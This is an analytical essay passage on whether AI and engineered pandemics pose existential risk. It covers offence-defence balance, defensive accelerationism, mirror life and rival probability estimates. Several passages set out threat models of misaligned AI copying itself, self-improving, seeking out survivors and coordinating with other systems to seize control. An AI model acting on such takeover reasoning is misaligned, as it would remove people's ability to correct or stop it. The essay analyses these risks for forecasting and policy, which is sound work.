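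The closest equivalent to the cost ratio is the extra money and time needed to make an AI system safe, compared with what it takes to build the system without that work. A careful company could easily afford safety work that added 5 per cent to the cost, but a company in a race might skip work that took several more years. This resembles offence dominance, except that a developer can test its system, restrict it, or decide not to build it, whereas a country cannot choose how strong its enemies will be.

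The number of failures people can tolerate also matters. Suppose five companies each have a 95 per cent chance of keeping control of their most powerful system. If those chances are independent, the probability that all five succeed is only 77 per cent. People might recover from one failure if the other companies' systems could help contain it, but they might not if the uncontrolled system were far stronger than the rest.

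Speed could decide which of these happens. *The offense-defense balance rarely changes* uses the past as reassurance, but a commenter there replied that a big enough swing could still destroy humanity. The commenter expects that somebody could immediately copy the first human-level AI to thousands of computers, and that the copies might then improve themselves too fast for anyone else to catch up. Copying would probably be quick, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The rapid self-improvement is much less certain. If it happened, the defence might already have lost by the time people faced a security problem with an attacker and a defender.

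The idea that attack is easier than defence is a weaker reason for grouping engineered pandemics with AI than it first appears. It applies fairly well to engineered pandemics, less clearly to AI misuse, and only by analogy to misaligned AI that is still under human control.

### Defensive accelerationism

If people can change the balance between attack and defence, speeding up defence may make technology safer. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this case in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* and called the approach d/acc, for defensive accelerationism. He wants faster progress on defences such as clean indoor air, vaccines and secure software. This is similar to Bostrom's differential technological development, but Buterin emphasises building defences more than holding back dangerous research. He also prefers defences that do not depend on a powerful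 central authority, so his approach would avoid anything like the High-tech Panopticon.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that asking whether attack or defence has the advantage is probably not very useful, since the goal is to help defence either way. That makes sense for someone choosing what to build, but people who want to restrain AI or biotechnology need to know whether defence can catch up, because restraint is much harder to justify if it can.

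The main objection is that defence may not arrive in time. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that society must build layers of protection before AI-enabled biological weapons are clearly advanced or somebody has shown that they work. Defensive accelerationism works best if people act on a danger they have not yet seen, but governments tend to pay for protection after a disaster, as many did with masks in 2020, when everyone was trying to buy them at once.

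Some defensive technology also helps attackers. A tool that finds software flaws is useful to both sides, although a respirator has little use in an attack. Even a purely protective measure can encourage aggression if only one country has it. The Soviet Union stockpiled vaccines for its own people while it was developing biological weapons, according to Scharfman and Strahle. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that people who worry about catastrophes put too much effort into defensive technology and too little into political institutions that can investigate threats and work with allies. Defensive technology and political institutions are compatible, and supplying respirators worldwide would require both.

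Buterin does not think defensive technology is enough for AI, which he considers fundamentally different from other inventions. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he proposed making users, and perhaps developers, legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment, to give people more time to prepare.

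## Irreversibility and whether a pandemic could cause extinction

A defence that comes late is still useful if people can repair the damage afterwards. The last of the four criteria, irreversibility, is the claim that they could not repair the damage from advanced AI or an engineered pandemic. People who say this may mean any of four things:

- Nobody can un-invent the knowledge behind a technology.
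- Nobody can recall the dangerous thing after someone releases it.
- Society gets no second try, because the first serious failure leaves people unable to learn from it and do better.
- The outcome is permanent.

Bostrom argues that people can't un-invent a technology, just as they can't put a ball back into the urn in his metaphor. But this applies equally to harmless inventions, so it doesn't explain why AI and biotechnology need special treatment. Knowledge of how to make weapons can also be lost. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that much of the practical skill in a biological weapons programme disappears when the team breaks up.

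### Harms that people could not fully undo

In the 1920s the American chemist Thomas Midgley discovered that adding lead to petrol made engines run better. Leaded petrol was still sold somewhere in the world until 2021. Lead doesn't break down, so a lot of it is still in the soil near busy roads, and the damage it did to children's brains lasts for life. But society had a chance to correct its mistake. In the countries that banned leaded petrol, lead levels in people's blood fell steeply, and children born later suffered much less.

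Midgley also helped to develop CFCs, which were used in fridges and spray cans and turned out to destroy the ozone layer. Some of these gases stay in the atmosphere for about a century. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to phase out CFCs. Scientists expect the ozone there to return to its 1980 level around 2066. The phase-out worked because CFCs do not reproduce, so the amount in the air began to fall after factories stopped making them. A contagious virus that escaped from a laboratory would reproduce, so closing the laboratory would not stop it from spreading.

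The Covid-19 virus reproduces, and nobody has been able to eradicate it. By most estimates it has killed more than ten million people. Even so, scientists developed vaccines within a year, economies recovered, and governments can prepare better for the next pandemic if they choose to.

All three harms were irreversible in some ways, but none was existential. An existential catastrophe has to be permanent for humanity as a whole, not just for its victims. "No second try" is a weaker condition. A pandemic that killed 15 per cent of the world's population might be over before anyone worked out how to stop it, but the survivors could still learn from it.

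People can stop some pathogens even after they have spread. Health workers stopped the 2003 SARS outbreak after about 8,000 known cases, mainly by finding and isolating patients, and a worldwide vaccination campaign had eradicated smallpox by 1980. Whether people can stop a pathogen depends on how easily it spreads, how soon they notice it, and whether it can survive outside humans.

### Published AI weights

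A developer that publishes a model's weights can later delete its own copy, but not the copies others have downloaded. In 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to take them down, but the model stayed available.

A company that keeps a model's weights private can still publish them later, but it can't recall them once they are public. This matters because people often discover what a model can do only after its release, and if the weights are already public, the company can only warn people. If testing before publication has a 2 per cent chance of missing a serious danger in any one model, the chance that at least one dangerous model is permanently available after 35 publications is about 51 per cent.

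Published model weights are less dangerous than a virus in one respect, because they do nothing until somebody runs them. They may also become less dangerous with age, since an old model is a poor tool for breaking into computers that newer models have helped to secure. This applies less to biology, where an old model's advice would stay useful for as long as people remained vulnerable to the same diseases.

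Publishing a model can't be undone, so it removes one way of correcting a mistake, but it doesn't by itself deprive society of a second try or make any harm permanent. It also has the benefit of letting outsiders study and adapt the model. Irreversibility is a good reason to test for longer before publishing, but not necessarily a reason never to publish.

A misaligned system is much easier to correct while people still control it, because they can switch it off or retrain it. If it took control, all four kinds of irreversibility could apply: people would still know how to build it, they could not shut it down, it might prevent them from trying again, and it might keep itself running indefinitely. But saying that a system has taken control already assumes most of this. People disagree mostly about whether a misaligned system could take control, and much less about whether they could regain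 it afterwards.

The dispute about pathogens is whether the damage would be permanent. Almost everyone accepts that a pandemic could be a global catastrophe, but many people doubt that one could cause extinction.

### Why extinction by disease would be so difficult

Estimates vary for the smallest population that could survive in the long run, but suppose it is about 7,000 people. A pandemic would then have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent of humanity to cause extinction. The deadliest strain of Ebola kills up to about 90 per cent of the people it infects. If a disease killed 90 per cent of everyone alive, more than 800 million people would be left, roughly as many as were alive around 1750.

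A disease would also have to reach nearly everybody. In the simplest epidemic model, an infection with a reproduction number of 2 would leave more than 1.6 billion survivors even if it killed everyone it infected. With a reproduction number of 10, it would miss about one person in 22,000, or about 370,000 people. The real number of survivors would probably be higher, because people do not mix at random. Some live on remote islands, and others could cut themselves off. In 1918 American Samoa quarantined passengers arriving by ship and had no influenza deaths. Western Samoa, less than a day's sail away, let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its population.

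Some people would probably survive infection too, because immune systems vary. Even after the myxoma virus, Australia still has a great many rabbits.

Sceptics also doubt that a designer could give a pathogen every dangerous property at once, because changing one property tends to affect others. When a Dutch team altered a bird flu virus until it could pass between ferrets through the air, the ferrets infected this way became ill but none died. A designer would also struggle to find out whether a pathogen worked as intended in people, since animals are imperfect substitutes.

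People would also change their behaviour, presumably more for a deadlier disease. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) cites an estimate that lockdowns and similar measures in Wuhan and the surrounding province may have reduced Covid cases 67-fold by the end of February 2020. Extinction would require such measures to fail in every country, because one successful country could have millions of survivors.

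Thorstad adds that there is hardly any precedent for disease wiping out a mammal species. The only confirmed case is a rat on Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. He also mentions a thousand-page study that the US government commissioned in 2014 on gain-of-function research. The largest death toll it modelled was 80 million, about 1 per cent of the people alive today, and it did not discuss existential risk.

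Biologists believe that a skin fungus has wiped out dozens of amphibian species since the 1970s. Normally a disease spreads more slowly as its victims become scarce, and it may die out before they do. But this fungus can persist in species that carry it without dying, so it can keep infecting a vulnerable species until none are left. A disease that lived only in humans could not do this, but one that also lived in animals or the environment might.

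### Replies to the sceptics

The most common reply is that nature is a poor guide to what people could design, because natural selection has never favored pathogens that could exterminate their hosts. Thorstad remarked that 10,000 repeats of Covid would not include even one existential catastrophe. One reader of his essay similarly objected that he should have imagined 10,000 different pandemics, some of them far more lethal than Covid.

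This criticism of arguments from the historical record is fair but has limits. Natural selection starts to act on a designed pathogen as soon as somebody releases it, and milder strains may take over, as they did with the myxoma virus. Also, the fact that evolution has not selected for something doesn't show that it is possible.

An attacker might release several agents instead of one. Suppose each agent kills nine out of ten of the people it reaches, regardless of which others they have survived. Three agents that reached everyone on Earth would leave about 8 million people alive, and six would leave about 8,000. But people isolated enough to avoid one agent would probably avoid the others too, so many more would survive. Releasing several agents makes a global catastrophe more likely, but the attacker would still need a way to reach the last few isolated groups.

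Hardly anybody has a motive to solve that problem. Ord suggests that, as a deterrent, a state might develop a pathogen that threatened everyone. Thorstad replies that nuclear weapons already deter enemies and are easier to aim. A state would also have to convince its enemies that the pathogen was real, and the evidence might help them prepare a defence.

The third reply is that a pandemic could be existential without killing everyone. Ord, quoted by Thorstad, says that most of the existential risk from natural pandemics comes from a permanent collapse of civilisation. If one person in 22,000 survived, a city of a million would have about 45 people left. They would struggle to keep a hospital or a power station running, and their grandchildren might not know how. The most accessible coal, oil and metal ores are also largely gone, so a second industrial revolution might be harder than the first.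 Recovery could also go wrong politically, for example if a cruel regime took lasting control.

Thorstad objects that Ord identifies what he would need to show but gives no argument for it. History provides some evidence of resilience. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions it struck, but their civilisation recovered. Up to 90 per cent of the population of Mexico and Central America died from disease, war and forced labour in the century after the Spanish arrived, and the survivors' descendants still live there. Survivors of a modern collapse would also have scrap metal, domesticated crops and libraries, and they would have thousands of years to rebuild. But nobody has seen a worldwide collapse. These disasters were regional, and trade and migration from elsewhere helped with the recovery, although in Mexico the outsiders were also conquerors.

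Thorstad describes scepticism about these risks as the expert consensus. But the papers he cites deal mostly with amateur biologists and with terrorists using existing methods, while Ord is concerned with everything that might become possible by 2100. Even people who take the threat very seriously don't think extinction is likely. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide for people choosing a career, reports estimates for the next hundred years that range from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. For familiar kinds of contagious disease, the sceptics seem to have the stronger argument about extinction. Their argument about permanent collapse is weaker because there is so little evidence either way.

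### Mirror life

Mirror life, the strongest proposed biological route to permanent harm, would avoid several of the sceptics' objections. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed components and its proteins from left-handed ones. Mirror life would consist entirely of reversed molecules. It does not exist, and it could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse all the molecules at once. But scientists might be able to make a mirror bacterium in a laboratory. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) says this could happen in the next ten to 30 years.

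In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should try to create mirror bacteria. Some had previously hoped to do so themselves, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. The scientists explain that immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might barely respond to reversed ones. Experiments have shown that mirror proteins resist the process by which immune cells cut up and display pieces of an invader, and do not reliably trigger antibodies.

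Ordinary bacteria constantly enter the body through small injuries to the skin and gut, and the immune system usually clears them. Mirror bacteria that entered the same way might keep multiplying. Because they would not need to be adapted to a particular host, they might infect people, livestock, wild animals and crops.

Reversed bacteria might also thrive outdoors. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. They could not use much of the food that ordinary life produces, but some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form. Adamala and colleagues think many environments contain enough of these nutrients for reversed versions of common bacteria to grow.

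If all this is right, mirror bacteria would not depend on passing from person to person, so killing their victims would not stop them from spreading. Like the frog fungus, they could persist elsewhere and infect the survivors later. An island that had closed its ports might still be exposed if birds carried the bacteria there. Adamala and colleagues cannot rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they do not predict human extinction.

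People probably couldn't reverse the damage from mirror bacteria. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some places, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean, and the bacteria would keep evolving. Engineers could make the first mirror bacteria dependent on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but this safeguard might fail, and others could repeat the work without it.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that the first successful experiment might also be the point at which defence becomes impossible, leaving no chance to correct the mistake. They see little use in the usual approach of adjusting the rules as problems appear, because there may be few reliable warning signs.

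### What scientists and governments have agreed

Nobody is known to be building a mirror organism now, although the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group with that aim as recently as 2019. In *Danger in the mirror*, Ireland (2026) describes the response to the 2024 warning. Participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Several American funders said they would not pay for such work. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but there was still none in February 2026.

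The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and would have few benefits beyond satisfying scientific curiosity. The firmest rule so far is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which in July barred federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, including, according to a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research by American organisations, including privately funded work, would require further legislation.

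Scientists still disagree about where to draw the line on mirror-life research. Mirror molecules on their own could make good medicines, because the body breaks them down slowly. The most disputed step is a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that makes proteins in cells. Some scientists want to forbid it because it would bring mirror life closer, and others want it for manufacturing drugs. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (BBC Science Focus, 2026), Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the 2024 warning, says the line should be well short of a mirror bacterium, because if it were drawn at the last possible point, crossing it even slightly would put the world at risk.

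Oehm also thinks this debate is easier than most because mirror bacteria are dangerous and not very useful, while mirror molecules offer benefits without much danger. A ban on the bacteria would therefore sacrifice few benefits. With AI, the same model is often both useful and dangerous, so the case for restraint is harder to make even if the danger is just as great.

### Doubts about mirror life

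David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, doubts that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. He told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also said that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness and that chemists could fairly easily make mirror versions of others. He thinks drug-resistant versions of ordinary pathogens are a much greater threat.

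Perrin's point about immunity matters because the warning depends heavily on it. Ireland also describes the evidence that mirror bacteria could evade immune defences as less certain than the evidence about antibiotics. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work. Even if Perrin is right about antibiotics, they would help hospital patients much more than wild plants and animals.

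The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises a September 2025 workshop at which one speaker said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was missing. Participants wanted to know whether mirror organisms could compete with natural ones for food, and whether anything would eat them. Others dispute how soon these questions will matter. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image molecules, says in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science".

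Researchers can test some of these doubts without making a mirror organism, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. Until they do, the claim that mirror life would be catastrophic is a serious hypothesis with expert support, but nobody has shown that it is true. Mirror life also fits poorly with the idea that mass destruction is becoming easier to carry out, since Adamala and colleagues say that creating a mirror organism would require large investments and major technical advances.

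### A pathogen does not look for survivors

A virus or a mirror bacterium has no aims, so it will not try to find people in a sealed shelter or on a remote island. A capable misaligned AI might, if it expected them to interfere with its plans. It might also harm them without looking for them, by using the land and energy they needed.

Such an AI system could cause an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. If it took control and kept it, people might live comfortably but never again decide their own future. A pathogen cannot hold power over survivors, so it can destroy humanity's potential only by killing people or leaving them unable to rebuild.

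The two dangers also develop differently over time. A contagious pathogen may spread too widely to contain within weeks of its release, but survivors' prospects usually improve after that, as they gain immunity, develop vaccines or move away from each other. Mirror bacteria might be an exception if they spread through the environment. An AI system may be easy to switch off at first and become harder to remove as people give it more responsibility or as it gains power in other ways.

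The strongest arguments against extinction by disease don't apply to AI. Natural immunity is no defence against a machine, and isolation might be little protection from one that was looking for people. But unlike a virus, AI needs electricity, chips and repairs, and people still run the power stations and chip factories. A system that killed everyone today would soon stop working, so its control could become permanent only if machines could do those jobs without people.

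## Toby Ord's risk estimates and their rivals

No pandemic has ever ended civilisation and no AI system has ever taken control of the world, so nobody can estimate the probability of either from past cases. The best-known estimates are in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which gives his own probability that each of various dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years.

| Cause | Ord's estimate | Per cent |
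|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
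| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 16.7 |

The entries add up to about 19 per cent, not 16.7, partly because simple addition double-counts the cases in which two of the dangers would have struck. If the dangers are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17.8 per cent, and rounding can account for the remaining difference.

A risk of 1 in 30 per century is about 0.034 per cent a year if it is constant, because 1 − (29/30)^(1/100) ≈ 0.00034. But Ord doesn't think the risk is constant. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview from the week the book came out, he said he did not expect a catastrophe from AI or an engineered pandemic the following year, and that the danger would come as the technologies matured.

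AI and engineered pandemics are the two largest named risks in Ord's table, but "unforeseen" risks tie with engineered pandemics, and "other" risks are not far behind. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), the researcher Michael Aird was surprised by how high both entries were. The "other" category has only five members: dystopian regimes, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. If they share a 2 per cent risk, at least one of them must have a risk of 0.4 per cent or more, four times Ord's figure for nuclear war. Unforeseen risks could hardly be a third exception, since nobody can hold back a technology before knowing what it is, but they are a better argument for institutions that can deal with surprises.

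### How Ord reaches the figures

Ord could start from evidence when estimating natural risks, because our species has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 1 per cent per century, our chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion (0.99^2000). *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to set upper limits on the annual risk. At 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had less than one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years, so the true natural risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, it would have had about one chance in ten, so the risk is probably lower than that too. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests a risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 per century, which is close to Ord's figure for natural pandemics.

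This argument covers only dangers that have been present all along. For AI, Ord multiplies two guesses. He gives a 50 per cent chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20 per cent chance that they would then lose control of their future, for an overall risk of 10 per cent. This method lets readers disagree with one guess and keep the other. Someone who now considers such AI almost certain this century, but accepts the 20 per cent, would put the risk at nearly 1 in 5.

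Ord gives no such calculation for engineered pandemics. When interviewers asked why he rated them over 300 times as dangerous as natural ones, he answered that natural selection favours pathogens that spread, whereas people might deliberately try to kill everyone. He mentioned gain-of-function research, state weapons programmes and cults, but said that gain-of-function research contributed little of the existential risk because the altered strains would not differ much from wild ones. In his 2024 talk, however, he listed this research among the sources of extreme pandemics that had concerned him most in the book. The two statements are consistent if in 2024 he was thinking of disasters that were not existential, but they leave it unclear where most of the 1 in 30 risk comes from.

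All the figures also include a guess about how people will respond. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that if humanity kept mostly ignoring these dangers, the total risk would be about 1 in 3. He expects growing alarm and a few near misses to prompt enough action to halve it. So two people could agree about how dangerous a technology is and still give different figures because one has more faith in governments. Ord's faith may have weakened a little, since he said in 2024 that spending on defence against future pandemics had been disappointing even right after Covid.

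A list of risks by final cause leaves out some of what makes them likely. Ord estimates that war between great powers adds more than one percentage point to total existential risk, over ten times his estimate for nuclear war. This is presumably partly because a country at war would take more chances with other weapons. Someone who ranked political conditions instead of technologies might put such a war near the top.

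### How precise the figures are

Ord calls the figures "subjective estimates" and says readers of his book need not accept them. He published them because words like "serious" could mean almost any probability. He intends them to show the right order of magnitude, and writes that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". That would put misaligned AI between about 3 and 30 per cent, engineered pandemics between 1.1 and 10 per cent, and nuclear war between 0.03 and 0.3 per cent. On these ranges, engineered pandemics could be a greater risk than AI, but both would remain well above nuclear war.

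Aird thought a factor of three was remarkably confident for this subject. The real risk from AI cannot be a hundred times Ord's estimate, because that would exceed 100 per cent, but it could be a hundred times lower. A commenter suggested that the factor of three reflects rounding. Rounding to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale changes a number by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2. Rounding might explain the factor, but it doesn't justify the claim that the order of magnitude is right.

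The AI figure is also ambiguous. Ord mainly discusses a system that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse of AI and a gradual transfer of power to it. The table has no separate entry for either. If the 1 in 10 estimate leaves them out, Ord must think the total risk from AI is higher.

In February 2024, Ord said that none of his estimates for climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI had "moved that far". He thought the risk from climate change had fallen because emissions were on a lower path than the worst scenarios and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they considered likely if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the invasion of Ukraine, the likely end of the last arms-control treaty between the United States and Russia, and the departure of a foundation that had supplied about 45 per cent of the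 funding for work on nuclear peace.

Ord saw some changes that raised the risks from pandemics and AI, and others that lowered them. Covid had exposed weak institutions, but it had also shown how fast scientists could produce vaccines. In AI, competition between the largest technology companies had intensified, but governments had begun to take the risk seriously. He was partly reassured that the leading systems were language models, which were not inherently agents and might level off near human ability because they learned from human writing. Both points are less reassuring now, because AI systems routinely work as agents and in 2026 they proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades.

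### Whether the figures have any support

Thorstad concludes that the pandemic chapter of *The Precipice* contains no argument for Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. Ord describes the rapid progress of biotechnology, a series of laboratory escapes and the history of state weapons programmes. Thorstad and other sceptics accept most of these facts, so the facts alone cannot explain why Ord's number is so high. The escapes, for example, are a reason to fear another pandemic like that of 1918, but hardly anybody thinks such a pandemic would have a 1 in 30 chance of ending civilisation for good. Thorstad also objects that Ord reports how many scientists the Soviet programme employed but not how far it fell short of a useful weapon. He says that Ord offers a question instead of an argument when he asks what will happen once a group like Aum Shinrikyo can create a global pandemic.

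Thorstad also puts the burden of proof on Ord. He argues that a figure as high as 1 in 30 needs strong evidence, because most events have no realistic chance of ending civilisation and probabilities can be far smaller than 1 in 10,000.

The best reply is that the estimate covers a whole century. One of Thorstad's readers wrote that amateur biology in 2085 may be much more dangerous than it is now, and that nobody could yet have empirical evidence of this. This is a good answer to anyone who treats the mild historical record as proof that the risk is tiny, but it supports 1 in 30 no better than 1 in 3,000. Another reader expected the risk to rise but still found Ord's figure "very ad hoc and opaque", and noted that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too.

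Thorstad seems to be right that the book does not derive the number, and Ord does not really claim that it does. The open question is how much weight others should give to the judgement of someone who has studied the subject for years but cannot fully set out his reasons. Aird said that just learning Ord's views had shifted his own considerably.

James Fodor, another critic, tried to make the reasoning explicit. Aird (2020) includes Fodor's figures in a database of risk estimates. For extinction by an engineered pandemic, Fodor multiplied five probabilities:

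- a 1 per cent chance that a pathogen capable of causing extinction is possible at all;
- a 10 per cent chance that making it becomes feasible within a century;
- a 20 per cent chance that somebody produces and releases it;
- a 10 per cent chance that public health measures fail in every major country;
- a 10 per cent chance that medicine fails too.

The product is two in a million, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's estimate, though Fodor counted only extinction and Ord also includes permanent collapse. Fodor warned against taking the result very seriously. It is fragile because small changes to all five factors multiply into a large one. If each probability were three times higher, the product would be 243 times higher, or about 1 in 2,000. The steps may also be more closely connected than the calculation allows. Somebody who set out to cause extinction would try to make a pathogen that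 medicine could not stop, so given the first three steps, the chance that medicine fails might be well above 10 per cent.

Fodor estimated the risk from misaligned AI at 0.05 per cent. He gave a 50 per cent chance that AI surpasses people at essentially everything, and 10 per cent chances each that it could take control, that it would have a reason to, and that its control would be permanent. Rohin Shah replied with his own estimates of 80 per cent for the first step, 10 per cent for AI systems having both the motive and the ability, and 99 per cent for permanence. Multiplied together, these give about 8 per cent, close to Ord's figure.

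Shah's estimate is roughly 160 times higher than Fodor's, and nearly all of the difference comes from two disagreements. Fodor doubts that intelligence is enough to gain power, because that also takes loyalty and coordination among large numbers of people. Shah thinks that AI systems that wanted power could almost certainly take it by working together. Fodor also thinks that an AI in control might later change its aims, while Shah sees little reason to expect a system that had subjugated humanity to become kinder. Neither can prove his numbers, but readers can see what the two disagree about, which they can't do with Ord's figure for pandemics.

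### Estimates from past attacks and accidents

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) estimates the risk from biological weapons and research in three ways. It takes one estimate from a 2008 survey and bases the other two, which are far below Ord's, on data about past events.

The second model starts from the US government study of gain-of-function research that Thorstad also cites. The study put the annual chance that an American laboratory accident would cause a global pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, which the study rated about as serious a risk as accidents. They then multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, to get a 0.016 to 0.8 per cent chance of such a pandemic each year. They assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics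 would be existential, which gives an existential risk of between 1 in 625,000 and 1 in 12,500 over a century.

The last step affects the result most and is the only one without good data. They admit that the 1 in 10,000 is "somewhat arbitrary". If it were 1 in 100, the upper estimate would be 0.8 per cent per century, about a quarter of Ord's figure.

Their third model uses a power law, in which every tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack less likely by the same factor. Earlier research suggested that a terrorist attack with chemical or biological weapons has a probability of about x^(−0.5) of killing at least x people, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about a third as likely. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is then (5 × 10⁹)^(−0.5), or about 1 in 70,000. If there is one attack a year, and a disaster of that size has a 10 per cent chance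 of leading to extinction, the risk of extinction is about 1 in 7,000 per century.

The exponent for war is 0.41, so about one war in 10,000 would kill more than five billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of these worst cases, and that a tenth of those would lead to extinction. That gives an extinction risk of about 1 in 20,000 per century. The combined risk from terrorism and war is roughly 0.019 per cent, about 1/170 of Ord's estimate.

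Even this calculation is a very long extrapolation. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, and the model extends the pattern to attacks a billion times deadlier. Over that range, small errors in the exponent matter a lot. Changing it from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the estimate about ninefold, and changing it to 0.6 lowers it by the same factor. The formula also implies that every attack kills at least one person, but in the record that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, only one of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 killed anybody. The model may therefore overstate the risk from ordinary terrorists.

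Models based on history may understate future risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that such models miss the main source of that risk, technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons. Unlike Ord's estimate, their low estimates are for a century in which the dangers resemble those of the past. Thorstad considers even these low estimates poorly supported. Snyder-Beattie has since made biosecurity his career, so he evidently did not think they justified ignoring the risk.

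Their paper assumes that humanity could otherwise last for over a million years, and that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 per cent of its current level. Even under the lowest estimate of the risk, each year of life saved would cost about $1,600. But this depends on counting the lives of people in the distant future. If benefits count for 5 per cent less with each year of delay, the cost under the same estimate rises to $16 million. A person who gives full weight to future generations could therefore treat engineered pandemics as a priority even if they thought the risk was far below 1 in 30, while most other people would need a much higher probability.

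### The 2008 survey and the 2022 tournament

The survey that Millett and Snyder-Beattie quote was conducted informally at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. Participants estimated the probability that various dangers would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimates were 5 per cent for superintelligent AI, 5 per cent for weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, 2 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 1 per cent for nuclear war. The median for extinction from any cause was 19 per cent. People who attend such a conference are probably more worried than average, and the organisers did not test their forecasting skill or correct for who chose to reply.

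The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a much more careful exercise. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurately predicting near-term events. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the participants answered 59 questions, first alone and then in separate groups of experts and superforecasters. The organisers then merged expert groups with superforecaster groups so that each side could hear the other's case and revise its answers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants had an incentive both to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

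The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were alive. Ord's figures also include permanent collapse and permanent dystopia, so they should be somewhat higher than the tournament's even if everyone agreed about the dangers.

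| Cause | Ord, 2020 | Oxford survey, 2008 | Experts, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 5% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 2% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 16.7% | 19% | 6% | 1% |

Months of debate hardly brought the two groups closer. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, call this the most puzzling result, since the participants had incentives to persuade each other and exchanged millions of words. They say that the groups disagreed most about AI. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the estimates was much larger for engineered pathogens, where the experts' median was a hundred times the superforecasters' by the end. The organisers asked about engineered pathogens in a separate survey at the beginning and end of the tournament because they feared that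 open discussion might spread dangerous ideas. The experts' median rose from 0.7 to 1 per cent over that period, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent.

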